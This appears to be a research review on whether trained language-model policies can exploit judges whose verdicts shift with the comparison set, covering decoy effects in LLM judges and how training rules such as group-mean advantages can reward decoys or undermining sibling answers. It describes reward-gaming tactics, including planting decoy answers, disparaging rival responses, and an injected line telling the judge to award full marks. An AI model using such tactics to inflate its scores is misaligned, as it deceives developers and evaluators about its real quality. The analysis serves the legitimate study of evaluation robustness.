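# Can optimized policies exploit judges whose verdicts depend on the comparison set?

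## What is a context-dependent judge, and what counts as exploiting it?

Many requests to language models, such as writing a cover letter, have no single correct answer, so developers rely on comparisons. A person or a second language model looks at several answers to the same request and says which is better. Developers use these verdicts to train models, to choose among a model's drafts and to rank competing models on public leaderboards. But a verdict may depend on which other answers the judge sees, as well as on the merits of each answer. Marketing researchers have known since the early 1980s that adding a third product that hardly anybody buys can lead a shopper who is undecided between two others to favour one of them. If judges of AI outputs can be influenced in the same way, a model could get better verdicts by changing the competing answers and leaving its own unchanged.

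### Policies, judges and comparison sets

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy is the rule that picks the system's next action. A language model picks the next piece of text given the text so far, so *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses "policy" as another name for a language model. For studying judges, it is more useful to define a policy more broadly, as any model, or any process that produces models, whose outputs a judge evaluates and which someone then trains or selects based on the verdicts. This includes a company that builds ten chatbots and keeps the one with the best score.

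The best-known way to train against a judge is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model that scores individual responses, then train the policy to produce responses that score highly. If annotators keep preferring answers with a worked example, the policy learns to include them more often. Best-of-n selection uses a judge to filter the policy's output without changing the policy. For example, the policy drafts eight replies to a customer, and the customer receives the one the judge prefers.

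Judges differ in how many candidates they evaluate at once. A pointwise judge scores one candidate alone. For example, a template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for an integer from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge chooses between two candidates, such as Response A and Response B to the same question. A listwise judge ranks or scores three or more together. In one test in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the judge receives four completions of a prompt and picks the best. The comparison set is all the candidates that a judge sees together or that a ranking pools together. A pointwise judge sees only one candidate, so its raw score cannot change when other candidates are added or removed.

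### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Write P(x | A) for the probability that a judge picks candidate x from the set A. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the condition that, for any two candidates x and y and any two sets A and B that contain both,

P(x | A) / P(y | A) = P(x | B) / P(y | B)

A judge is context-dependent when its relative verdict on some pair of options changes with the rest of the set. Otherwise, the odds that it favors x over y stay the same whatever other options are in the set.

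Xu and colleagues illustrate the condition with three guesses at a stranger's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats, so when only "dog" and "cat" are on offer, each wins half the time and the odds are 1 to 1. Adding "feline" introduces a clone, an exact or near copy of a candidate already in the set. Cat-lovers are indifferent between the two cat words and split evenly, so "dog" keeps 1/2 and the cat words get 1/4 each. The odds of "dog" over "cat" are now 2 to 1, which violates IIA. To satisfy IIA while treating the two cat words alike, a judge would have to give each of the three words 1/3. The combined share of the cat words would then rise from 1/2 to 2/3 only because a synonym was added.

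Satisfying IIA therefore doesn't show that a judge is good. Here, a sensible crowd violates IIA, and the judge that satisfies it is the one vulnerable to being flooded with copies. Xu and colleagues argue that human preferences over text routinely violate IIA because almost any message has a near-equivalent.

Common methods for turning comparisons into scores assume IIA all the same. The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate i a single strength score s_i and derives every pairwise probability from a difference of two scores:

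P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_j − s_i))

Two candidates of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a candidate with a one-unit lead has a 73% chance. In larger sets, each candidate's probability of winning is proportional to e^(s_i), where s_i is its strength. Economists call this the logit or Luce model. The odds of x over y are then e^(s_x − s_y), which doesn't depend on any third candidate, so IIA holds by construction.

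*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) relaxes this by letting every other candidate z in the set raise or lower the utility of x by its own amount. This is a useful model of a context-dependent judge, but it has many more parameters to estimate than the logit model, 379 instead of 19 for twenty candidates. Choices from sets of a single size aren't enough to recover those parameters, so a log of only head-to-head contests can't settle whether the judge's verdicts depend on the comparison set.

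### Attraction, compromise, similarity

The attraction effect is one of three named departures from IIA. It occurs when a new option is plainly worse than one of two existing options (the target) but not the other (the rival), and adding it makes people choose the target more often. The new option is called a decoy because it is unlikely to win but raises another candidate's chance of winning. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a nice pen and a sum of money, where adding a plain pen makes more people take the nice one.

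The compromise effect favours the option in the middle. In one camera example, buyers split evenly between a cheap model and a mid-priced one. When an expensive model is added, the mid-priced camera keeps its half and the other two get a quarter each. In the similarity effect, a new option takes proportionally more from the option it resembles, as "feline" did from "cat".

Some of these effects violate regularity as well as IIA. Regularity is the condition that adding an option never raises another option's share, or P(x | B) ≤ P(x | A) whenever B contains everything in A. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) point out in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* that every violation of regularity violates IIA, but not the other way round. The pet and camera examples violate only IIA because no existing option's share rises, while the pen example also violates regularity because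 the nice pen's share does rise.

Suppose every member of a crowd has a fixed ranking of all the options. Anyone who picks the pen out of three things also picks it out of two, so adding an option can never raise the pen's share. It can still change the ratio between the original two options' shares, so a violation of IIA may reflect only a mixture of tastes. But no mixture of fixed rankings can violate regularity. If the pen's share rises, the added option must have changed how somebody ranked the original two.

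These effects don't give a general rule for what a third option will do. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, observe that the effects can make opposite predictions. If the third option is an inferior version of the target, the similarity effect predicts that the target will lose share relative to the rival, because the third option resembles it, while the attraction effect predicts that the target will gain. The evidence from people is also uneven. Cai and Pleskac (2023), in *Where are the context effects?*, pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations and found that all three effects reliably moved relative shares, but that attraction and compromise only weakly moved absolute ones. Rath and colleagues trace some failed replications to decoys that were not both clearly worse than the target and competitive with the rival. How strongly these effects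 carry over to language-model judges has to be measured.

### Verdicts that shift and rules that pool

Context can affect the verdict itself, as when adding a weak answer changes how a listwise judge rates two good answers relative to each other. It can also enter through the rule that combines many verdicts into one score, in which case the scores can change even if every individual verdict stays the same.

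Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, analyse a rule that ranks options on each attribute, awards points by rank and averages the points using attention weights. Suppose such a rule scores answers on correctness with weight 8 and on brevity with weight 9, giving one point for last place, two for the next place up, and so on. The target is more correct and the rival is briefer. With two candidates, the target scores 8×2 + 9×1 = 25 and the rival scores 8×1 + 9×2 = 26, so the rival leads. Adding a decoy that ranks between them on correctness and is the longest of the three changes the target's score to 8×3 + 9×2 = 42 and the rival's to 8×1 + 9×3 = 35. The target now leads, although it is still more correct than the rival and the rival is still briefer, because the decoy widens the target's lead on correctness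 from one place to two. The paper considers a single consumer, but the arithmetic is the same when the attributes are separate benchmarks and the total determines a league table.

Rankings from pairwise judging can also depend on the comparison set, even though the judge never sees a third candidate. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. Ranked by win rate against B, A is ahead of C, 60% to 40%. Ranked by win rate against A, C is ahead with 60%, since A gets 50% against itself. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a language-model judge's rankings shift with the choice of baseline opponent. To address this, they propose comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results, which brought the rankings closer to human ones in their data.

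That reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it. In a full tournament among A, B and C, all three average 50%. Adding a clone of B raises A's average to 53% and lowers C's to 47%. A Bradley–Terry fit to a balanced tournament ranks candidates by total wins, so it also now puts A above C. When the verdicts do come from one strength score per candidate, adding a clone cannot change how A and C rank, aside from sampling noise.

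### The test for shaping the set

A simple experiment can test whether the comparison set affects a judge's verdicts. It keeps the text of one candidate and one rival fixed, changes the rest of the set, and checks whether the candidate's standing against that rival changes. For a judge that picks winners, "standing" means the odds of picking one over the other; for a ranking, it means the gap between their scores. Running the experiment once on raw verdicts and once on pooled scores shows at which stage the context has an effect. The experiment should also shuffle the order of the candidates, because adding an entry can change the others' positions and language-model judges are prone to position bias.

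A policy shapes the comparison set when it raises its score by changing which other candidates are present, without improving its best candidate. Finding that a judge is context-dependent shows that there is something to exploit, but not that a policy can influence the set or would be rewarded for doing so. Both depend on how training or selection assigns credit.

Real improvement gives a different result on the test. If an author rewrites an answer so that it beats its rival 60 to 40 when the judge compares only those two, the answer keeps its lead when the extra candidates are removed.

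Persuasive or deceptive text also stays with its answer from one comparison set to another. An invented citation or a line instructing the judge to award full marks may fool the judge. That can be a worse fault in the judge than any decoy effect, but it does not depend on which other answers are present. Some cases are mixed, such as an answer that warns against "the other responses", which may work better in some sets than in others. Even then, the policy gained its advantage through what it wrote, and the fix is to change how the judge reads a single answer.

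A candidate exactly as good as its rival will win at least 60 of 100 votes about 3% of the time. If a developer enters ten such candidates, each with its own 100 votes, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one reaches 60. If the developer publishes only that one, its score is inflated by luck. However, no candidate has changed another's standing, and the published candidate would be expected to win 50 votes in a second round of 100.

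### A worked example

A target and a rival each win half the time. Adding an inferior version of the target changes the shares to 60% for the target, 38% for the rival and 2% for the newcomer. The table compares these shares with those IIA would require, and with a case in which the newcomer is a weaker copy of the rival.

| Comparison set | Target | Rival | Third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and rival only | 50% | 50% | – |
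| Inferior version of the target added | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| The same addition if IIA held | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Weaker copy of the rival added | 49% | 31% | 20% |

The decoy violates IIA because it raises the odds of target over rival from 1 to about 1.58. On the Elo scale that many leaderboards use, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, that is a gain of about 79 points for a candidate whose text has not changed. The decoy also violates regularity, because the target's share rises from 50% to 60%. Yang and Brandenburger's method measures how far the result is from any mixture of fixed tastes. To reproduce the result, such a mixture would need a share of minus 10% for choosers who would take the target out of two but the decoy out of three.

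Such verdicts also violate a looser condition, which Davis-Stober and colleagues call simple scalability. Under this condition, each candidate has one strength score, and a formula turns the scores into shares, so that a candidate's share rises with its own score and falls with everyone else's. If the target and rival split evenly as a pair, their scores are equal, and they would also get equal shares in the larger set. Replacing Bradley–Terry with another formula that uses one number per candidate would therefore not repair a ranking built on such verdicts.

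The remaining explanation to rule out is chance. An experimenter needs nearly 400 verdicts on each of the two sets to have an 80% probability of detecting a true rise from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

Adding a weaker copy of the rival splits the rival's support, which gives the target almost exactly the same odds against the rival as adding the decoy does, 49 to 31. This doesn't violate regularity, because no existing option's share goes up. A policy rewarded for the target's own share would gain ten points from the decoy and lose one from the copy. If the policy is rewarded for finishing ahead of the rival, both additions increase its reward.

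## How much do the other candidates change a judge's verdict?

The ten-point gain in the worked example was hypothetical. Experimenters have looked for real shifts like it in people since 1982 and in language models since at least 2023. Most run the test described above with two options and then with three, and compare how often the judge picks the target.

### What a decoy needs to work on people

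In 1977 the psychologist Duncan Luce noted that no data had violated regularity. Five years later the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto published the first demonstration of the attraction effect, which violated it. Rath and colleagues list later demonstrations in gambles, consumer goods and judgments of shape, and in animals including hummingbirds and honeybees.

In 2014 two papers, one by Frederick, Lee and Baskin and one by Yang and Lynn, reported weak, inconsistent or even reversed attraction effects. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect can fail when people already strongly prefer one of the original options, have trouble seeing that the decoy is worse, differ in how they weigh the attributes, or have strong feelings about the decoy itself. A list of exceptions like this can make a theory hard to refute, so a later test that avoided all of them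 is especially informative. Trendl and colleagues (2021) used choices between films and found an effect of zero. They concluded that the attraction effect may be limited to stylised stimuli.

Rath and colleagues think such failures have another cause, which they illustrate with rectangles. Suppose people must pick the largest of three. The target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the rival is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. The decoy is as wide as the target but shorter, and it is wider than the rival. People who judge by area, however, see that it is smaller than both, with an area of 40 against 50. In their experiments, rectangles in a triangular layout produced no attraction effect overall, but one did appear with star-shaped figures for which the decoy was much more clearly worse than the target than it was worse than the rival.

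They explain this by counting wins in pairwise comparisons. The target beats the decoy and ties with the rival, so it leads by one win to none if the rival only ties with the decoy. If the rival also beats the decoy, each has one win and the decoy has changed nothing. On this account, an option that is simply worse than both others helps neither, and an experimenter can check a decoy in advance by comparing it with each of the other two.

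### Products and job applicants

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) ran the classic decoy experiment on language models in *Instructed to Bias*. They described frying pans, phones, cars and properties by price and quality rating, then added a decoy that was worse than one product (the target) but not worse than the other (the rival) on every count. They presented the options in every order. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often a model chose the target when the decoy was present. Instruction tuning is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses.

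| Model | Training | Target is the dearer product | Target is the cheaper product |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | Pretraining only | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | Instructions and human feedback | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | Pretraining only | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B | Pretraining only | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | +24 | −3 |
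| GPT-4 | Instructions and human feedback | +38 | +5 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies human-like biases. The evidence for decoys is mixed, since most tuned models show the effect in only one of the two columns. GPT-4's 38-point shift is very large, but the model shows no significant effect when the target is the cheaper product.

Some of the negative numbers have simple explanations. DaVinci almost always chose the last option. Across all orders, a judge that always does this picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three. Its score falls 17 points even though it still picks the target as often as the rival. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive target almost every time even without a decoy, so its score had little room to rise. Huber, Payne and Puto had warned about this kind of strong prior preference.

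In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. For a nursing job, the target had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, the rival had six and three, and the decoy had two and five. The instructions weighted the two qualifications equally and asked for a one-letter answer. With the decoy present, GPT-3.5 chose the target more often in all six occupations tested, and GPT-4 did so significantly in five.

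They then moved the third applicant through every combination of the two qualifications. Applicants worse than the target on both qualifications generally helped the target, and applicants worse than the rival on both helped the rival. Those worse than both the target and the rival had little influence, as the tally of pairwise contests would predict. A "phantom" decoy, who was better than the target but had no work permit, also tended to help the target, though less consistently. GPT-4 also showed a compromise effect, choosing the target more often when an applicant with one year of experience in one area and eight in the other made the target the most balanced of the three.

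Mechanical engineering, where one qualification was a university degree, was the exception among the six occupations tested with GPT-4. The original decoy had a lower degree than the target and had no effect. When the decoy had the same degree as the target but less experience, GPT-4 chose the target significantly more often. GPT-3.5 was sensitive even to irrelevant similarities, since the decoy raised the target's chances only when the two had the same gender. Both results suggest that a decoy works better when the judge can easily compare it with the target.

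Warning the models about the decoy effect didn't reliably reduce it. Valkanova and Yordanov added a long explanation of the effect to the prompt, with an example and advice to compare applicants in pairs and ignore dominated ones. The average bias did not fall significantly in either model. In GPT-4, the warning reduced or even reversed the effect for some occupations and slightly increased it for others. The test covered only six occupations, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

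The order of the applicants mattered a great deal. In one order for the nursing job, adding the decoy moved GPT-4 from almost never choosing the target to almost always choosing it. Each of GPT-4's averages comes from 600 answers, but these are 100 repeats of each of six orders, so they are better evidence about one prompt than about hiring in general.

Valkanova and Yordanov also point out that an applicant could exploit the bias by submitting a fake, slightly worse CV alongside their real one. This would change the comparison set without changing the real CV. Their experiment shows that the trick could work against those two models, but they did not look for applicants who had tried it.

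Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, mapped context effects in several GPT models. They found attraction, similarity and compromise effects, along with repulsion, in which a decoy drives choices away from the target. These maps differed somewhat from human ones. The models were also sensitive to context when they wrote suggestions or lists of pros and cons, so the effects are not limited to one-letter answers. Xie and colleagues describe these patterns qualitatively and don't establish how large they are.

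### Dominance in long answers

A judge can easily see that three years and six years beat two years and five. Two essays on the same subject are rarely so easy to compare. One may be clearer and the other more thorough, and the judge has to infer both qualities from the text before weighing them. If a decoy works only when its inferiority is easy to see, an arbitrary weaker essay should be a poor decoy. Essays are probably more like the films that produced no effect in people than like the frying pans.

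Dominance is sometimes obvious between long answers. For example, a copy of an answer that lacks only the final step is plainly worse than the original. Answers that one model writes to the same prompt may also be similar enough to compare easily. Tests with numerical attributes cannot show how often this happens or whether it changes a judge's verdict.

*The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) comes closest to a decoy test on long texts. It compared nine language models with 540 people on three questions about Covid-19 treatments. Each model read three articles at a time and rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5. One article was accurate, one (the target) contained misinformation, and the third was either a random article or a decoy with more blatant misinformation. People rated articles they opened from simulated search results. The table shows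 the target's average rating with the random article and with the decoy.

| Treatment | People | GPT-4o, four searches in one conversation | GPT-4o, one search at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitors and ARBs (blood-pressure drugs) | 3.95 → 3.98 | 3.02 → 3.51 | 3.06 → 3.14 |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 3.68 → 3.62 | 2.88 → 3.27 | 3.29 → 3.44 |
| Monoclonal antibodies | 3.96 → 4.01 | 3.29 → 3.62 | 3.26 → 3.54 |

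The decoy barely changed people's ratings of the target overall, although it did change them in some subgroups. On the blood-pressure drugs, people who opened the decoy first rated the target 4.44. The decoy significantly raised GPT-4o's ratings on all three topics when the conversation included the model's earlier ratings, but on only one topic when each search stood alone. In the standalone searches, the decoy lowered GPT-3.5's rating of the target by 0.4 to 0.7 points on every topic.

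These figures don't quite answer the question about relative verdicts, because Liu and He tested whether the target's own rating changed, while independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns the target's standing against the accurate article. If a decoy raises a judge's ratings of both articles, their relative standing may not change. The published test statistics also match a count of 180 ratings per condition, from 45 repeat runs on each of four search pages. Repeat runs show how stable a model's ratings of those articles are, but four pages per topic are few for a conclusion about medical articles in general.

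### A large test with category labels

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a much larger test on a recent system and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The system, Jev, is a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev sorted customer requests into categories, with news stories as a control. For each text, the experimenters took the correct label and the strongest wrong one, added a third label and measured the odds between the original two. They made nearly 300,000 calls, balanced the order of the original two and repeated each condition to subtract the model's run-to-run noise.

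Every kind of added label changed the odds. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted them by a factor of about 1.2 in either direction. A paraphrase of the wrong label shifted them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. Many of these shifts cancel out across texts, so the average net shift is much smaller.

A label similar to the wrong answer, when listed last, took probability from the wrong answer and raised the odds of the correct answer by about 10% on average. This is a similarity effect, the opposite of what attraction would predict. A label similar to the correct answer made no detectable difference. A paraphrase of the wrong answer, also listed last, raised the correct answer's odds against the wrong answer's original wording by about 44%. The correct answer's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, because the paraphrase took almost all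 its probability from the original wording.

A policy facing a judge like this would gain by entering answers that resemble its rival's, if its reward depended on finishing ahead of that rival. Entering answers that resemble its own would bring no detectable gain. Short labels may not produce attraction because they have no scores on which one label could visibly dominate another.

The effect grew with the length of the list. With four options, the odds typically shifted by a factor of about 1.3, and with 255 options, most of them irrelevant, they shifted by a factor of about 2.8. On average, the longest lists also shifted the odds against the correct label.

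Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with two small open models. Kev-4B scores each option separately, and its odds barely changed. Adding a single label changed the odds by a factor of about 2 to 3 in a version of Qwen3.5-4B that received all the options in one prompt. Most language-model judges also receive all the candidates in one prompt, but this result may not apply to a capable judge, because the Qwen model had no instruction tuning and was right only 55% of the time on the harder pairs. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed the dependence on the list but lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points.

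### Reversals among free-text answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested free-text answers directly. They took the answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers to each prompt from different language models, and used two Llama 3 models as judges. Each judge ranked answers A, B and C, then A, B and D. The researchers counted how often the judge's preference between A and B reversed.

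The 8-billion-parameter judge reversed its preference in 10.5% of cases when the changing answer came last and 17.0% when it came first. For the 70-billion-parameter judge, the rates were 7.1% and 13.5%. In Jev, too, an added label that resembled one of the original two had a larger effect when it came first. The same Llama judges also gave circular verdicts, preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C, in 10.8% and 7.6% of cases, respectively.

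It is hard to say how much of this the third answer caused. Tripathi and colleagues kept A and B in the same order, so a change in their order can't explain the reversals, but they don't report how often the judge reverses itself on an identical set. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave six other judges the same pairs twice and got a different verdict in 7% to 14% of cases on preference data. Those judges sampled their answers with some randomness, so their rates don't transfer directly to the Llama models, but the figures are about as large as most of the reversal rates.

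The third answers were also whatever the collection contained, rather than answers chosen to be worse than A and competitive with B. The reversals therefore cannot separate attraction from similarity and don't show what a policy could achieve by choosing the third answer deliberately.

### Why the 35% figure is not a decoy effect

In their main experiment, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations for testing chatbots, and recorded which answer each of four judges preferred. They then told another model to make the losing answer more assertive, longer and more complex, or more flattering, without changing the facts. When the judge compared the two answers side by side, its preference flipped in about 35% of cases. When it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the order of the scores flipped in about 9%. These results aren't evidence about decoys,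 because the experiment changed one of the two answers instead of adding a third.

The experimenters kept the same two candidates throughout and changed the text of one of them. The flip rates show that judges are more sensitive to surface features when they compare answers. These rates are not evidence of a decoy effect, because a policy that wins this way does so by writing an answer that fools the judge.

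A second dataset suggests how comparison amplifies the effect of style. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs in which both answers followed all of the formatting instructions and differed only in style. When judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers side by side, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. A judge that avoids ties has to pick a winner even between answers it would score equally, and it may do so based on tone.

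Another of their tests suggests that separate scoring didn't look robust merely because a seven-point scale is too coarse to register much. The judge had to identify the better of two answers, one of which broke formatting instructions. Rewriting the faulty answer in an assertive style made side-by-side verdicts much less accurate but left separate scoring about as accurate as before.

### Position in longer lists

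Reordering the candidates changes a judge's choice more often when there are more of them. Ye and colleagues measured how often a judge kept its choice when they changed the order of the answers. With two answers, the rate ranged from 57% for ChatGPT to 83% for Claude 3.5. With three or four, it fell below 50% for most of the six judges.

Part of that fall is due to chance, since a judge that picks at random agrees with itself half the time with two answers, a third of the time with three and a quarter with four. Even so, the rates are low enough that a single ordering is weak evidence of which of four answers a judge prefers. In a listwise test that always puts the decoy in the same place, a position effect could easily look like a decoy effect.

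Averaging over all orders removes most of this problem. The experimenter should also look at the odds between target and rival, because a longer list alone can lower the target's share, as DaVinci's tendency to choose the last option shows. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over every order. Rajput and colleagues measured odds, averaged them over both orders of the original two labels, and separately reported how the shift depended on the added label's position.

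Position affects the choices of AI shopping agents too. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark called ACES, agents built on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. A seller might therefore gain more from a better position than from a decoy. The paper's review of known biases bases its discussion of decoys on a 2023 experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, which tested language models on short product descriptions rather than agents browsing a shop.

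### What the experiments have measured

The attraction effect is best established for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choosing between options with two simple attributes. In those choices, it ranges from zero to 38 percentage points, depending on the model, the order and the decoy. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and in the hiring and product tests they answered without reasoning first, so the results are weak evidence about current judges that reason before giving a verdict.

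The most reliable measurement on a recent system comes from Jev, where adding a similar label changed the odds by about 10% and adding a paraphrase changed them by about 44%. This is clear evidence of context dependence, but only in a classifier choosing among short labels. For free-text answers, reversal rates of 7% to 17% could reflect a real effect, a good deal of noise, or both.

No judge in these experiments compared several answers sampled from one model. Best-of-n selection produces this kind of comparison set, as do training methods that score a group of answers to the same prompt together.

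## When does training or selection reward a policy for shaping the comparison set?

Whether a policy learns to exploit a context-dependent judge depends on which outputs receive credit. Suppose a policy writes three answers to one question, and a bad answer makes the other two look better. A reward rule that gives each answer its own score makes the bad answer less common, while one that gives all three the best score in the set makes it more common.

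### How one output affects the scores of the others

For a fixed prompt, the policy π draws outputs y_1 to y_n independently. A judge receives the whole set S and gives y_i the score f_i(S), which may depend on both y_i and the other outputs, called its siblings. Suppose the developer wants to maximise the expected total score, J = E[f_1(S) + … + f_n(S)].

Policy-gradient training changes the model's weights so that some outputs become more likely and others less likely. Write g(y_i) for the gradient of log π(y_i), which is the direction of change that raises the probability of y_i. Training multiplies each output's direction by a number, its credit, and takes a step along the sum. For the total score, the full gradient is

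∇J = E[ Σ_i f_i(S) g(y_i) ] + E[ Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} f_j(S) g(y_i) ]

The first term credits each output with its own score. The second credits it with its siblings' scores, which it may have changed. The second term averages to zero with a pointwise judge, because the siblings' scores are then unrelated to y_i, but usually not with a context-dependent judge. It contains all of a decoy's effect on its siblings' scores.

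Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that several common training rules differ only in the weight α that they put on this second term. On average, each rule moves the weights in the direction

E[ (own(y) + α · ext(y)) g(y) ]

Here own(y) is the expected score of output y when its siblings come from the current policy, and ext(y), its externality, is the expected total score of those siblings when y is in the group. The full gradient has α = 1, and own-output credit has α = 0. Subtracting the group mean from each score gives α = −1/(n−1), so an output gets less credit if it raises its siblings' scores. The proof assumes that the outputs are independent and that the judge treats siblings symmetrically, so the result covers a judge with position bias only if the developer shuffles the order of the outputs.

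### Three good answers, or two and a decoy

Suppose three good answers each score 6, and replacing the third with a bad answer changes the scores to 7, 7 and 2. The table shows the credit the third answer receives under each rule. The scores are invented, and the credits are derived here.

| Credit rule | Third answer is good | Third answer is bad | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 6 | 2 | −4 |
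| Own score minus group mean | 0 | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| Total score of the set | 18 | 16 | −2 |
| Best score in the set | 6 | 7 | +1 |

Own-output credit doesn't reward the decoy. The bad answer adds two points to its siblings' scores but none to its own, so training makes it rarer. The good answers' scores include those points while decoys remain, but the bonus disappears as the decoys do.

If the set-level score is the total, the same decoy, scored by the same judge, could lower it in a small set and raise it in a large one. In a set of three, the decoy loses four points and its siblings gain two in total. If each sibling gained one point regardless of set size, the total would be unchanged in a set of five and three points higher in a set of eight. Subtracting the group mean discourages this decoy at every set size.

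If the set-level score is the best score in the set, the decoy raises the reward even in a set of three. All three outputs receive a credit of 7 instead of 6, and training reinforces the bad answer as strongly as the good ones. For this to happen, training must compare the set with another one, because subtracting the group mean from identical credits leaves zero for every output.

Developers can also reward each output for what it adds to the set. In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) credit output i with the score of the whole set minus the score of the set without it. Suppose the set's score is the best score in it, and the judge scores the remaining answers afresh whenever one is removed. Removing the decoy returns the two good answers from 7 to 6, so the decoy's credit is 7 − 6 = 1. Removing one good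 answer leaves the other at 7 next to the decoy, so neither good answer gets any credit.

A developer might save money by reusing the original scores instead of judging the smaller set again. Removing the 2 from 7, 7 and 2 leaves a best score of 7, so the decoy now gets no credit. Reusing scores is harmless with a pointwise judge, but with a listwise judge it introduces an error, because the two remaining 7s still reflect the decoy's presence. In this example, correcting that error by rescoring would reward the decoy. Rescoring also costs more, since Gao and colleagues note that a judge of whole sets must make n extra calls per group.

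### Why a group mean rewards pushing siblings down

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training method that samples several outputs for a prompt and compares each output's score with the group mean. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a form that then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Some versions leave out the division.

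Subtracting the group's mean score reduces noise without changing what training rewards when the judge is pointwise, but with a listwise judge it can reward an output for lowering the others' scores. If an answer scores 7 and its two siblings score 6, the mean is 6.33 and the answer's advantage, its score minus the mean, is +0.67. If the answer still scores 7 but lowers its siblings' scores to 4, the mean falls to 5 and its advantage rises to +2. Crediting the answer with only its own score would give it 7 in both cases. A rule that followed the full gradient of the total score would discourage lowering the siblings' scores, because the total falls from 19 to 15.

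Dividing by the standard deviation removes the bonus for a larger lead in this example. Both advantages become 1.41, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the lead. But creating a lead is still rewarded. An answer that ties with its siblings at 6 has an advantage of zero, and if it lowers their scores to 4 while staying at 6, its advantage rises to 1.41. These figures are this report's own calculations.

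Gao and colleagues compare the undivided version to a zero-sum tournament in which each output's reward is its lead over its siblings. An output therefore gets a bonus when it makes its siblings look worse. This isn't always harmful, since an excellent answer may make ordinary ones look worse, and it deserved to win anyway. But an answer would get the same bonus if it lowered the judge's opinion of its siblings by warning against them, without being any better itself.

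Leaving an output's own score out of the average doesn't solve the problem, because its siblings' scores still depend on it. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) find the same flaw in training for the best of several attempts. There, an output's credit is its expected improvement over the best of a few siblings, so each output also affects its siblings' credits. They recalculate the siblings' credits without that output before averaging them. This takes little extra compute because a separate verifier has already scored each answer on its own. A listwise judge would have to score the reduced sets again.

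Gao and colleagues tested the predicted effect by training a 9-billion-parameter model to match the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to survey questions. The reward penalised an output for repeating another output's answer to the same question. With two outputs per question, subtracting the group mean cancelled this penalty completely, and the model collapsed onto the most common answer. Its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49, while training with the full gradient reduced it to 0.08. The reward was a formula, so the experiment supports the mathematics but does not show that a language-model judge creates the same problem.

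### Scores with a fixed total

Many comparative verdicts have a fixed total. If a judge picks one winner, the shares sum to 100%, and if it ranks three answers, the ranks sum to six. An output can then gain only what its siblings lose, so the two terms of the full gradient cancel and the gradient of the total is zero whatever the policy writes.

Own-output credit still trains the policy in this case. It reinforces outputs that would win against siblings drawn from the current policy, so training moves towards a best response to that policy. As the policy changes, so do the siblings, and the best response may change too. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy may keep cycling from B to A to C and back to B.

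When the total is fixed, the group mean is constant, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update. Both rules reward an output for lowering its siblings' shares, because this raises its own. But training still doesn't favor decoys. In a set where the target wins 60% of the time and the decoy wins 2%, own-output credit makes the decoy rarer.

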